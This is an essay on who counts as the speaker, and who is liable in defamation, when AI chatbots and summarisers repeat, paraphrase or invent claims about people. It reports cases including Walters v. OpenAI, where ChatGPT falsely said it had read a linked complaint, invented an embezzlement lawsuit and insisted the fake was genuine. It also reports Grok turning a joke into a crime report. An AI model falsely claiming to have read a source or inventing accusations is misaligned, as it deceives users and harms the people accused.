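# Who Is the Speaker When an AI System Repeats or Paraphrases What a User Said

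## How an AI system can repeat a user, and who might count as the speaker

Chatbots, AI search summaries and AI writing tools build much of their output from things people have typed. For example, a chatbot might draft a complaint from a user's description of a quarrel with a builder, or a social network's software might condense thousands of posts about a match into a headline. If what people typed is false and damaging, the output can spread it. An output is an echo if it repeats, rewords, summarises or builds on content that a user supplied, in the current conversation or in an earlier post.

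A person whose reputation suffers from an echo has to decide whom to sue, and a court has to decide whose statement it was. The obvious candidates are the user who supplied the claim and the provider, meaning the company that offers the AI system to the public. An attribution rule is a legal rule that determines whose statement it was. Judges and legislatures made most existing attribution rules for newspapers, booksellers and websites. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that legal scholars have discussed AI and free expression for more than a decade. But many of them had in mind search engines and recommendation algorithms, which mostly rank other people's words without changing them. The choice of rule also affects how AI systems are designed, because a provider that expects to pay damages for echoes has reason to build a different product from one that does not.

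### From prompt to output

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how software generates prose from these probabilities by drawing one token from the distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A 300-word answer takes several hundred repetitions.

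The text so far, or context, contains the provider's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, including the user's words, with markers between the parts as in a play script. The model processes these markers as tokens like any others. So the context records who said what, but nothing in the generation process guarantees that the output will preserve that record.

Providers also add material that the user did not supply in that conversation. Some comes from retrieval, in which the software searches for relevant documents or posts and adds them to the context. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can generate responses from posts on Musk's social network X. Other material comes from memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail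 among the sources that a later answer can use. A claim that a user made in March can therefore reappear in June, and deleting the March chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. ChatGPT may list the sources of a personalised answer below it, but the list can be incomplete and disappears when the user shares the conversation by link, so someone who opens the link may see no sign of where the claim came from. User claims may also reach later answers more slowly through training, because OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

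Once a claim is in the context, the model can copy or paraphrase it, and researchers have some idea of how. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier tokens, in four open models of about seven or eight billion parameters. They scored each head on two tasks. Some heads raised the probability of the next token in a random string, which is verbatim copying. Others raised the probability of the later parts of a whole word or name, as if they were carrying its meaning. Few heads were among the top scorers on both tasks.

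The team then disabled the top-scoring heads by replacing their activity with an average value. Without the verbatim heads, a model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and find synonyms. Without the meaning heads, it got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy surface text. Models could copy ordinary English words in either case, since both routes can carry them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 verbatim heads in Llama-2-7b and had it copy a sentence of literary prose, it paraphrased the sentence instead, keeping the gist but changing the order and dropping the phrase "not without pleasure". Losing a short phrase like that is harmless in a literary sentence, but losing "allegedly" could change what a speaker claimed. The four models tested are small by 2026 standards, and the split was less clean in one of them, Pythia-6.9b. The experiment is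 good evidence that copying and paraphrase can run side by side in one model, but weaker evidence about how any particular commercial chatbot separates them.

The same loop also produces invented facts. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, none of that text is labeled true or false. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The proof treats any text generator as a classifier that counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misclassifies.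 No classifier can tell true birthdays from false ones without having seen them, so in a simplified setting the rate of invention is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, a freshly trained model should invent at least about a fifth of its answers about birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

Later training reduces such errors, but models get no credit on the usual tests for admitting ignorance. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. Another OpenAI model from 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. o4-mini was still slightly more accurate, at 24% to 22%. OpenAI concludes that models can avoid inventing answers by abstaining, and that developers have been scoring them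 in a way that discourages it.

The theorem is about facts from training, so it does not apply directly to an echo, which usually starts from text already in the context. But it does suggest how models embellish. Reports of fraud convictions often go on to mention a prison term, and a model that continues this pattern can produce a number of years that nobody gave it.

Quoting a source, paraphrasing the source and making something up are different acts for a journalist, but a language model does all three by repeatedly picking the next token. A court that wants to tell them apart will learn more by comparing the output with what the user supplied than by looking for the point where the software stopped copying and started composing.

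### Lee Moran, roofer

A made-up case makes the comparison easier. A user tells an AI system that a roofer called Lee Moran has a conviction for fraud. This is false; Moran has never faced a charge. The echo might then take any of these forms:

- (a) The system quotes the claim back to the same user, as something the user mentioned.
- (b) The system rewords the claim in a review, and the user posts the review.
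- (c) The system shows other customers a summary that reads "one reviewer alleges fraud".
- (d) The system drops the attribution, and the summary reads "Moran has a fraud conviction".
- (e) The system adds a prison sentence that no user ever mentioned.
- (f) A stranger asks, "Is Moran a fraudster?", and the system answers "Yes".

Only the person who made the original claim sees the quotation in (a). In (b), a person reads the text, or at least could, before anyone else sees it. The summary in (c) still attributes the claim to a source, but it changes a conviction, which a customer could check in public records, to "alleges fraud", which is weaker and harder to disprove. Dropping the attribution "one reviewer alleges" in (d) changes what a reader will believe. No human supplied the prison term in (e), although the system generated it from something a user wrote. In (f), the stranger supplied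 the only damaging word, and the system agreed with it. The system's "Yes" echoes the stranger's question, and perhaps also the first user's claim, if retrieval brought that claim into the context.

### Uttering, choosing and standing behind

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Forms of Talk* (1981) that the word "speaker" combines several functions that usually, but not always, belong to one person. The animator is "the talking machine" that produces the sound. The author selects the sentiments and the words. The principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say" and whose position they establish. When a politician gives a speech abroad through an interpreter, the interpreter utters the words the audience hears, a speechwriter may have written the original, and the speech announces the politician's policy.

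Quotation also divides the roles. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Both are speakers of the remark in a real sense, Ann as its animator and Don as its author. Don is held to account for it in the story, while Ann takes her own stance toward it. Goffman adds that the "he said" need not appear. If someone asks for a colleague's exact words, the bare reply "Shut the window" counts as the colleague's command, because the question has already framed it. Without the question, the same sentence would be an order from the person talking. This is why (a) and (d) can differ even with almost identical wording. The user in (a) knows from the conversation whose claim it is, but a customer reading the bare summary in (d) has no such frame and will take it as a plain assertion.

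The three roles sort the Moran variants fairly well, but Goffman's author chooses both the sentiment and the wording, and a paraphrase splits these between the user and the model. In the reworded review and both summaries, the accusation is the user's and the wording is the model's. The quotation is the only case where the user clearly chose both. In the case of the invented prison sentence, no person chose the sentiment or the wording.

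The dispute over liability is about who fills the role of principal. Goffman describes the principal as a person active in some social capacity, such as a member of a group or the holder of an office. Software fits that description badly, which leaves the people and companies around it, and lawyers disagree on how many of those there are. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who wrote an early study of chatbot libel, treats only the user and the company as possible parties, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a Bloomberg Government article by two practising lawyers, divides the company into the system's owner, developer and deployer. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a note from the law firm Benesch, raises the possibility that no one has published an output that appears only because a user asked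 for it.

When one firm makes the model and another offers it to the public, it matters to consider them separately as possible speakers. If a home-repairs website rents its assistant from a developer, the website decides to show customers summaries of reviews, while the developer's training affects how often those summaries drop a word like "alleges". When the assistant retrieves a post, whoever wrote the post is another possible speaker, though that person may never have used the assistant and may not know it exists.

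Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, hold the company that deploys the system responsible. They argue that a company would be liable for errors in summaries written by people it hired, and should not escape that liability by using software instead. They say Air Canada tried to treat its website chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* reports that OpenAI argued in a federal case in Georgia that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements.

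The comparison with hired writers seems right for the two customer summaries, (c) and (d), where the provider addresses the public in a format it designed. It is less convincing for the review in (b), where the provider is more like a ghostwriter, because readers do not usually assume that a ghostwriter vouches for the client's claims.

Whether choosing the words is enough to make someone answerable is open to dispute. Larsen (2024), in *ChatGPT og afsenderroller*, a Danish article on ChatGPT and sender roles, describes the author as responsible for both the content and how it is expressed. Goffman attached commitment to the principal instead. If Larsen is right, a provider whose model composes the sentence could be answerable for an accusation even when it plainly came from a user. Under Goffman's scheme, a clear enough attribution, such as "one reviewer alleges", might leave the commitment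 with the reviewer. The common law treats people who repeat accusations much more harshly than Goffman's scheme would suggest.

### What Moran would have to prove

To win a defamation case in a typical US state court, Moran would need to show that the defendant published a false and defamatory statement about Moran to at least one other person, had no legal privilege to do so, and was at least negligent. Moran would also need to show damage, unless the law treats that kind of statement as harmful without proof.

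In defamation law, "publication" can mean communicating a statement to just one person other than its subject. The law has always covered one-to-one writings such as personal letters, as Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can qualify. Even the quotation in (a) arguably does, since the user is someone other than Moran, although it is hard to see what damage follows from repeating a user's own opinion to that user.

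Fault is harder to assess because the traditional framework presumes an identifiable human speaker, according to Bloomberg Government, and software has no state of mind for a court to examine. The inquiry therefore moves to what the company knew and how carefully it designed, tested and corrected the system. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, also stops courts from treating an online service as the speaker of information that someone else provided.

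These doctrines are changing. The American Law Institute (2026), whose summaries of the common law influence US judges, is drafting a new one on defamation and privacy that will cover issues raised by the internet.

### Klay Thompson and the bricks

A real case from 2024 shows several of these echoes at once. On 16 April, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots as the Golden State Warriors lost to the Sacramento Kings and missed the playoffs. In basketball slang, a "brick" is a shot that hits the rim and bounces away. Earlier that month, X had begun testing news summaries by Grok. According to Quartz, the feature replaced the trending section for paying users and turned the latest posts into a headline and a one-paragraph explanation. After the game, it produced a story about a "Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree".

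The summary stated that Thompson "has been accused of vandalizing multiple houses with bricks in Sacramento". It also reported that the authorities were investigating, several people had reported broken windows, Thompson had made no statement, the community was shaken and nobody had been hurt. The summary was fifth on the trending list when Engadget published *X's AI bot is so dumb it can't tell the difference...* Axelrod (2024) quotes the same text on the sports-media site Awful Announcing, so there is little doubt about what the summary contained.

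Its origin is less certain. Engadget supposed that Grok had taken the slang in posts about "shooting bricks" literally. Axelrod wrote that a viral post by a Los Angeles Lakers fan account had "apparently" fuelled it. Downer (2024), in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab...*, quotes a joke that many users had copied and reposted that night. Its narrator is "ok" but has shaking hands, a house "vandalized by bricks" and a missing window. The sheriff responds quickly, and when the police ask who did it, the narrator names Thompson. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025) repeats the slang explanation, with "reportedly" at nearly every step, but it lists only Engadget's report and so adds no independent support. All of these accounts infer the cause from timing and resemblance. The copied joke fits best because the summary follows its plot.

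If the joke was the source, less of the summary was invented than it first seemed. The Decoder (2024) counted the broken windows and the investigation among the details that Grok had made up. But the joke has a missing window and police asking questions, and its narrator is unharmed but has shaking hands, which could account for the absence of injuries and the shaken community. The "several individuals" may also come from the joke, because when many people post the same first-person story, a summariser that treats each post as true will report many victims. The city is probably Sacramento because the game was there. The remaining details, Thompson's silence and a closing remark that the motive was unclear, are stock phrases of crime reporting and have no counterpart in the joke. In terms of the Moran variants, the summary reworded its source, kept a vague attribution for the accusation ("has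 been accused") but dropped it for the investigation, and added details of its own.

The roles are more completely separated here than in Moran's case. Moran's accuser meant the accusation, but the basketball fans wrote a story in which Thompson was a vandal without meaning it, and their readers knew that. The summary presented the story as fact. xAI made Grok and X displayed the result, though the AI Incident Database lists xAI and Grok together as both the alleged developer and the alleged deployer. X printed a warning under the story that Grok was an early feature, could make mistakes and needed checking. Fans responded by posting mock confirmations, and Downer found the accusation still circulating after numerous users had pointed out the error.

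## Republication: why repeating an accusation counts as making it

Suppose a local newspaper prints "A former customer says that Lee Moran has a conviction for fraud." If the customer did say so, the sentence is true. Moran can still sue the newspaper, because a US court will generally ask whether the conviction exists rather than whether the newspaper quoted the customer accurately.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is the American Law Institute's existing summary of the common law of civil wrongs. Under section 578, a person who repeats defamatory matter is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it" (reprinted in Yale Law Tech, 2021). Lawyers call the repetition a republication. If the rule covers software, a provider whose system passes on a user's accusation is in the same position as a newspaper that prints someone else's accusation.

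### Why "someone told me" is no defence

Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* traces the old maxim that tale bearers are as bad as tale makers to a long common-law tradition. The main reason for the rule is that repeating an accusation can do the same harm as making it. A homeowner who reads that Moran is a convicted fraudster may hire someone else, no matter who made the claim first. Repetition also takes the claim to people the first speaker could not reach, and a respected repeater can make it more believable. If attribution were a complete defence, a publisher could spread any accusation by finding someone to make it, and the victim could sue only the source, who might be anonymous or penniless.

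A repeated accusation can be defamatory even when the publisher casts doubt on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* describes a 1985 Rhode Island case in which a newspaper reported a rumour that a developer was behind local fires. The newspaper wrote that residents who believed this "stretch available facts" and that fire officials suspected local children, but the court held that the report could still be defamatory. Newspapers can also be liable for text they did not write, such as defamatory letters to the editor and advertisements, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Republication in the Internet age*. A letters page is probably the closest parallel in older law to a website that displays reviews.

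Someone who repeats an accusation is treated as an original publisher, who is usually liable only if at fault. A newspaper that reasonably believed the customer would generally have a defence against a private person like Moran. A public figure would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the newspaper knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For online services in the United States, Section 230 may displace the republication rule altogether. The common law matters where that statute does not apply, which includes every other country.

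### Exceptions that a provider might claim

The fair report privilege protects accounts of official proceedings, such as trials, council meetings and government reports, because the public sometimes needs to know that someone made an accusation, even a false one. The account has to be substantially accurate and even-handed, and in many states the privilege then applies even if the reporter knows that a witness is lying. These conditions suit software fairly well, because a court can check them by comparing the output with the official record, without asking what the reporter believed. A chatbot that correctly summarises a trial transcript should be able to meet them, but one that repeats a user's false claim about Moran's conviction cannot, because there was never a trial to report.

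Neutral reportage is a newer privilege that comes from the Second Circuit's *Edwards v. National Audubon Society, Inc.* (1977), in which the New York Times had reported the society's charge that certain scientists were behaving as "paid liars" about the pesticide DDT. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the privilege generally applies only to an accurate, disinterested report of a serious charge that a responsible, prominent source makes against a public figure on a matter of public interest. Most courts that have considered it have rejected it. Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed two officials to proceed with their suit against a newspaper that had accurately reported a councilman's sexual accusations against them and printed a denial.

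Where the privilege exists, a chatbot summarising what a well-known organisation said about a senator could meet most of these conditions. The accuracy requirement is harder to apply. The court in *Edwards v National Audubon Society* protected a journalist who believes "reasonably and in good faith" that the report conveys the charges, without requiring literal accuracy. Since software holds no beliefs, a court might look instead at the provider's reasons for trusting its system, such as how often its summaries misstate their sources. The same court denied the privilege to a publisher who "espouses or concurs in" the charges, so a summary that drops the source's name and states the charge as fact would probably lose the privilege.

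In Moran's case, the defense fails on simpler grounds: Moran is a private roofer, and the accuser is an unknown customer. A few authorities, including a Texas statute, more broadly protect accurate reports of allegations on matters of public concern. Under those authorities, a provider could argue that the honesty of local tradespeople is a public concern, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* calls this broader protection a small minority rule.

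The wire-service defence, which dates from the 1933 Florida decision *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, protects newspapers that reprint stories from a reputable news agency. It applies only if the newspaper did not know the story was false, nothing in the story should have raised doubts, and the newspaper did not change it substantially. The defence is based on lack of fault, since a small newspaper cannot reinvestigate every dispatch and an established agency has earned some trust, which an anonymous reviewer has not. Even when a chatbot retrieves a genuine agency story, it usually rewrites it, so it may not meet the last condition.

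Another exception, closer to the situation of a private chat, is section 602 of the Restatement, under which a person may pass on a rumour, described as a rumour, if the relationship, the interests at stake and the likely harm make doing so reasonable. In one example, a father tells his daughter of a rumour that her fiancé is an embezzler, and the privilege protects him even though he does not believe it. A homeowner deciding whether to give Moran a house key has a comparable interest in being warned. But the speakers in the section's examples are friends and relatives of the listener. It seems doubtful that a company's software has such a relationship with millions of customers, and the argument for the privilege is even weaker for a summary that anyone browsing a website can read.

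### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Several of these exceptions depend on accuracy, so a provider needs to know how far its model can depart from the source. The leading US case on altered words is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost a post at the Sigmund Freud Archives after advancing his own theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped interviews with him and wrote a long article with extended passages in quotation marks. Masson sued over quotations he said were false.

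The Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words is not knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. American Journalism Review reports that five of the six disputed quotations differed enough for a jury to consider them. One quoted Masson as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that was not on the tapes. The Court did not think the sixth differed enough. It quoted Masson as explaining a change of name with "it sounded better", when on tape he had said that he just liked it. Masson eventually lost because, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required.

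Quotation marks made Malcolm's position worse because they led readers to expect the speaker's actual words. The Court allowed writers some latitude to interpret an ambiguous remark in their own words, but refused to extend it to invented quotations. An AI summary without quotation marks should therefore get more latitude than one that puts an invented sentence in quotation marks.

The test applies only partly to echoes, because Masson sued over words Malcolm attributed to him, while Moran would sue over an accusation somebody else made. For Moran, comparing the output with the user's words shows whether an exception that requires accuracy might apply, and which parts of the accusation came from the user. It doesn't show whether the accusation is true, since even a perfect paraphrase of a false accusation is false. The comparison matters more directly to a misquoted user. A customer who wrote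 "Moran overcharged me" could object to a summary that says the customer accuses Moran of fraud, since it makes the customer look like someone who carelessly accuses people of crimes.

Small edits can matter more than large ones. Changing "charged" to "convicted" replaces only one word, but it makes a new and more serious accusation. Changing "convicted" to "found guilty" is safe because the meaning stays the same.

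The same story can mean something different in a new context. A statement that a reasonable reader would recognise as parody is not actionable, so if Grok's story about Klay Thompson came from the fans' joke, Grok had no defamatory statement to repeat. The accusation then first appeared when Grok presented fiction as news, and its summary can be treated as a publication without relying on section 578.

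### What happened in Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a US radio host and gun-rights campaigner, brought the first suit against an AI developer over invented defamatory output, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). The dispute began with Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May 2023, the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, accusing his office of violating its rights during an investigation. Riehl had a press release about the foundation's suit and access to the complaint, which set out the accusations.

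OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one side's account, but it follows the chat log step by step. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. ChatGPT accurately described claims against the attorney general over the investigation, and the judge later agreed that the summary was accurate.

Riehl then started a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. The third time, Riehl asked "can you read this" and repeated the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

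Walters had never held either post and had nothing to do with the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one, along with a case number that belonged to an unrelated case. When Riehl asked about news reports, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. Riehl called the head of the foundation, who confirmed that the story was false. When Riehl then challenged ChatGPT, it answered that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

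In the first conversation, the model had the text of the complaint. In the second, it had a web address containing the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", but none of the accusations, so it invented the false story rather than repeating something Riehl had said. The accurate summary in the first conversation did repeat the complaint, and under section 578 it republished the foundation's accusations against Ferguson. The fair report privilege might well have covered that summary, although states disagree about whether the privilege extends to a complaint before a judge has acted on it. Walters had no reason to sue over the summary, so the court did not have to consider the question.

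### The three grounds on which OpenAI won

The state court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without giving reasons. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts three reasons for the ruling, any one of which would have been enough.

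Cason's first reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that Georgia law asks whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT screen both carried warnings about inaccurate output. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he established within about 90 minutes that the story was false.

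This ground is weaker than it looks. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT might be describing another lawsuit against Walters, drawn from non-public files. He also searched online for embezzlement accusations. An experienced user with the real complaint in front of him apparently thought the story was worth checking. The court answered, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it".

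The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect a developer. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and therefore had to prove actual malice. Nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this particular output would probably be false.

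The third ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires, and had not shown actual malice. Georgia courts can presume harm from a false accusation of crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption.

Cason did not rule that OpenAI had published nothing. Google did contest publication in a later Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but Adams (2026), ruling on a motion to dismiss, found that the plaintiff had alleged enough to show it.

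### Warnings and the accurate echo

The ruling does not bind other courts, and its decision on damages depended on unusual admissions. Other courts could still adopt its reasoning about warnings. Goldman, a law professor, observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, little remains to litigate over invented output. OpenAI argued that the result would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog.

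Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that a newspaper cannot print that John Smith is a child molester and escape liability by adding that this might be inaccurate, much less by putting a general warning on the front page. Under the Restatement, republishers are liable even when they say they do not believe the accusation, so a warning that it may be wrong should protect them even less. Users who accept a disclaimer may waive their own rights, but not those of the person the output is about. Volokh adds that labeling something fiction can prevent liability, but chatbot companies advertise their products as generally reliable.

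OpenAI's brief cites cases in which cautious wording defeated a claim, including one about a text full of phrases such as "we do not know" and "we believe". Those phrases showed readers how the writer regarded the disputed statements, while the disclaimer under every chat shows only that some outputs are wrong. ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link was more like the cautious wording in those cases, because it concerned the document Riehl wanted summarised. That reply is the most persuasive part of the ruling on meaning, and the hardest to apply to a customer reading about Moran.

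That customer has no copy of a legal complaint to compare with the summary, and no message saying that the system could not read its source. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) notes that the ruling does not settle what happens when readers do not know that a statement is invented. It contrasts Riehl with the general public, who were shown a Google search summary about a Minnesota solar company with cited sources beside it. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the summary.

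A warning that the software may hallucinate does not cover an accusation it repeats accurately. If a customer's review accuses Moran of fraud and the summary reports this correctly, a careful reader who heeds the warning and checks the review will find that the summary matches it, and may become more confident that Moran is a fraudster. To cover this case, the provider would have to warn readers that it has not checked whether reviewers are telling the truth. Even that is close to the disclaimer of belief that the Restatement treats as no defence.

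The evidence of care that helped OpenAI is also more relevant to accusations a model invents than to those it repeats. Training a model to stay closer to its sources should reduce made-up embezzlement charges, but a model that accurately summarises a false review still repeats the falsehood. A private plaintiff suing over a repeated accusation could ask what the provider did about accusations of crime in the material its model summarised, and the provider could not answer by pointing to its record of reducing hallucinations.

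### Taking part in publication: Australia and Canada

Australian courts ask whether the defendant voluntarily took part in communicating a statement, which is a broader test than whether the defendant repeated it. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), media companies had posted stories about Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, on their public Facebook pages, and readers had added comments that he said were defamatory. The High Court held by five to two that the companies were publishers of the comments because they had encouraged and assisted readers to comment by setting up the pages and posting the stories. It did not matter that the companies had not intended to convey any particular comment.

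*Google v Defteros* (2022) limited who counts as a publisher. A search for George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, produced a link to an old newspaper article that he considered defamatory. The High Court held, again by five to two, that Google had not published the article by linking to it. The link helped people find the article, but Google had not taken part in communicating its contents.

Together, the two cases suggest how an Australian court might approach generated text, though neither involved it. A home-repairs website that invites reviews looks like the media companies in *Voller* even before it summarises anything. Once its software includes a reviewer's accusation in a summary, the operator also loses the argument that worked for Google, because the reader sees the accusation without following a link. Being a publisher is only the first step to liability in Australia, and defences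 may still apply.

Canada's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Crookes v Newton* (2011), holding that a link alone does not publish the linked page, though repeating the defamatory content would. A lawsuit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac might have tested how this distinction applies to AI search summaries. MacIsaac said that Google's AI Overview, the generated text that often appears above search results, had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He learned of it in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled a concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

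MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in Ontario in February 2026. His claim held Google responsible for "foreseeable republication", according to Tech Newsday's *Canadian musician sues Google after AI Overview falsely identified him* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation* (2026) quotes a separate argument that the AI Overview was defectively designed. MacIsaac dropped the case on 29 July 2026, before any court tested the claims. The notice gave no reasons, according to Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

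MacIsaac has said that the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname. If so, the articles could have been accurate and the summary still false, because the error was in linking them to the wrong person. In that case there would be no original libel, as with the Thompson joke. The design argument would at least have applied to how the software decides that two people are the same.

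### Three summaries of Moran

In (c), customers read in the summary that "one reviewer alleges fraud". This is a republication under section 578, even though the accusation is attributed to a reviewer. None of the exceptions fits well. The milder wording may reduce the damage. Moran would still have to show that the provider was negligent, perhaps by pointing out that it displayed an unverified accusation of crime against a named tradesperson. The provider could reply that customers expect reviews to be unverified, and a jury might find that persuasive.

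The summary in (d), "Moran has a fraud conviction", is closer in wording to what the user wrote, but it leaves out the attribution. Section 578 makes the provider a publisher in both cases. The missing attribution matters more to the other questions. It rules out the rumour privilege, makes neutral reportage harder to claim, and strengthens the case for negligence, because the software removed words that might have made a customer cautious.

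The user may be responsible for the false conviction in (e), but if a court attributes the invented prison sentence to anyone, it would have to treat it as the provider's original statement. The added prison term could also do further harm, since a customer who might overlook an old conviction and a fine may not overlook two years in prison.

The reasoning in *Walters* helps the provider most when the software invents a claim, because the standard warnings describe invention and the provider's work on hallucination is meant to reduce it. A court that followed *Walters* closely could therefore find for the provider on the prison sentence its software made up, but against it on the accusation the software copied correctly from a customer.

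## Distributors: liability that begins with notice

A newsagent who sells a paper that calls Lee Moran a convicted fraudster helps to spread the accusation, but the common law treats the newsagent more leniently than the paper's editor. Under section 581 of the Restatement, someone who merely delivers or transmits defamatory matter that a third person published is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory. Lawyers call such people distributors, and the usual examples are bookshops, libraries and newsstands. But the same section holds radio and television stations to the standard of an original publisher.

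Before anyone complains, a newspaper must take reasonable care over what it prints, while a bookseller can sell a book unread. A distributor's liability usually begins when someone tells it about a particular libel, though a shop that stocks a notoriously scandalous author may have reason to know of one without a complaint. Once Moran has written to both the editor and the newsagent, their positions are much closer, since both would now be spreading an accusation they had reason to doubt.

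In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court explained why booksellers need this protection. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. The Court struck down the ordinance because under it booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books along with the obscene ones.

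### From CompuServe to AOL

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York applied the distributor standard to an online service. CompuServe gave its subscribers access to a newsletter called Rumorville, which another company wrote and uploaded. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over an item that called the competitor's business a "start-up scam". CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe knew about the item. The judge compared the service to a library or newsstand and ruled for CompuServe.

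A New York state court reached the opposite result four years later in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An anonymous user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board had accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy promoted itself as a family service and used content guidelines, screening software and board leaders to keep offensive posts off its boards. The court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher. A service that moderated its boards therefore faced more liability than one that did not, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year largely to remove that penalty.

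The statute refers to a "publisher or speaker" and doesn't mention distributors. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) tested whether that omission left distributors liable. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack. The advertisement gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which removed the post, but similar ones kept appearing. He argued that AOL became liable as a distributor once it knew about the posts.

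The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 barred the claim. It also reasoned that a service liable on notice would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about because it would risk liability only by leaving a post up. The court added that a service that looked for libelous posts on its own would gain knowledge that plaintiffs could use against it.

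Justice Clarence Thomas (2020) objected to this reading in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, in a statement he wrote when the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute about security software. Congress wrote "publisher" a year after a court had decided *Stratton Oakmont* based on the difference between publishers and distributors. Another part of the 1996 law made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if a third party had created it. Thomas thought it odd that Congress would silently abolish liability for knowing distribution in a law that expressly imposed it.

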